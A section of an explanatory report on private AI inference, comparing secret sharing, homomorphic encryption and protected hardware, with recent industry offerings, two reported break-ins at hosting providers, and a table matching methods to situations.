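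Servers can also switch between kinds of shares. ABY, a two-party system that Daniel Demmler, Thomas Schneider and Michael Zohner published in 2015, uses additive shares for multiplication, garbled circuits for comparisons, and XOR shares for choosing between two values. Switching helps only if it takes less work than it saves. De Viti and colleagues note that with a large prime modulus, preparing the random bits for a switch to binary can take almost as much work as doing the comparison directly, at least with the older method. The switch takes much less work if the servers prepare a random number together with all its bits, as Escudero and colleagues do.

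Taubert and colleagues use "hybrid" differently, for a model in which the user's computer runs some layers on unencrypted data and the server runs the others on ciphertexts. This can be much faster, but the user can see the weights of the layers that run locally.

### Protected hardware as a rival

By late 2026, the AI companies that offered private inference mostly used protected hardware. The model runs on ordinary numbers inside an isolated region of that hardware, without noise or rounds of messages. Before sending a prompt, the user's software requests an attestation, a signed statement from the chip that identifies the code it is running. The software sends the prompt only if that code matches the published version.

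Apple introduced its version, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too complex for its phones and computers. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple has since extended the system to Google's data centres, the first outside its own. Google announced a similar service in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the service runs Gemini models on Google's own chips.

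*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere launched its service on 16 September at no extra charge. The service pairs protected Intel or AMD processors with Nvidia graphics processors. The unchanged price suggests that the protection adds little to the cost of running the model.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 November that the company was still testing its version with a small group of business customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes the product as an alpha version with no published price.

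According to Cohere's *Security Model*, customers still have to trust several components, including the processor and graphics chip, their firmware (some of which is closed source), and Intel's service for checking attestations. Cohere says the design doesn't fully prevent attacks that infer secrets from timing, or attacks by someone with deep physical access to the machine. An observer can still see when requests arrive, how large they are, and which model they use.

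Some of the other systems are harder for outsiders to check. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open version of Apple's design, criticises Google's system as closed source, with no program files available for inspection. An outside assessment quoted in The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) found good protection against rogue employees and concluded that Google had limited the exposure of user data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Two servers under separate control give more protection to a data owner who worries about the company itself.

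*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two recent break-ins that didn't require breaking a chip. At the provider Phala, a breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker exploited flaws in the software that served the model to run malicious code inside the protected machine between 6 and 8 November. Attestation can prove which program is running, but not that it is safe. Volunteer reviewers had noticed in August that the routes the attacker used had no password, but they missed the flaws that made this dangerous.

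An attacker who breaks into one secret-sharing server gets only random-looking numbers, whereas a break-in on protected hardware exposes the prompts it is processing.

Hiding prompts also makes it harder to detect misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across a customer's requests and send staff a limited warning without the text of those requests. Such a check can run next to the model at ordinary speed on protected hardware, but on shares or ciphertexts it would be a second model with the same overhead as the first.

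### Which method fits which situation

The simplest way to keep a prompt private is to run the model on the user's own computer. Lim and colleagues note that this requires access to the weights and enough computing power. The table gives a reasonable first choice for other cases, based on the measurements and assumptions above.

| Situation | Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The model is public and fits on the data owner's computer | Run it locally | The owner has to buy and maintain the hardware |
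| Many hospitals want to train a linear model or small network together | Secret sharing between two or three servers | The hospitals must trust the operators not to collude |
| A hospital wants predictions from a company's small model, and no outside operator is available | Homomorphic encryption | Slow beyond simple models, and the server must follow the protocol |
| The same, but with a medium-sized neural network | Homomorphic encryption for matrix products, garbled circuits or oblivious transfer for activation functions | Heavy traffic, and the hospital must stay online |
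| Two organisations far apart need a few thousand comparisons | Garbled circuit | Traffic becomes a problem with millions of comparisons |
| A wrong result could harm a patient, and one server might cheat | Secret sharing with three or four servers and protection against malicious servers | More operators to recruit, any two of whom can read the data if they collude |
| The data must stay secret for decades | Shamir or additive shares, renewed regularly, with links that don't depend on breakable encryption | Renewal doesn't stop operators who collude |
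| Users want answers from a large language model at normal speed | Protected hardware | Users must trust the chip makers and the software inside |
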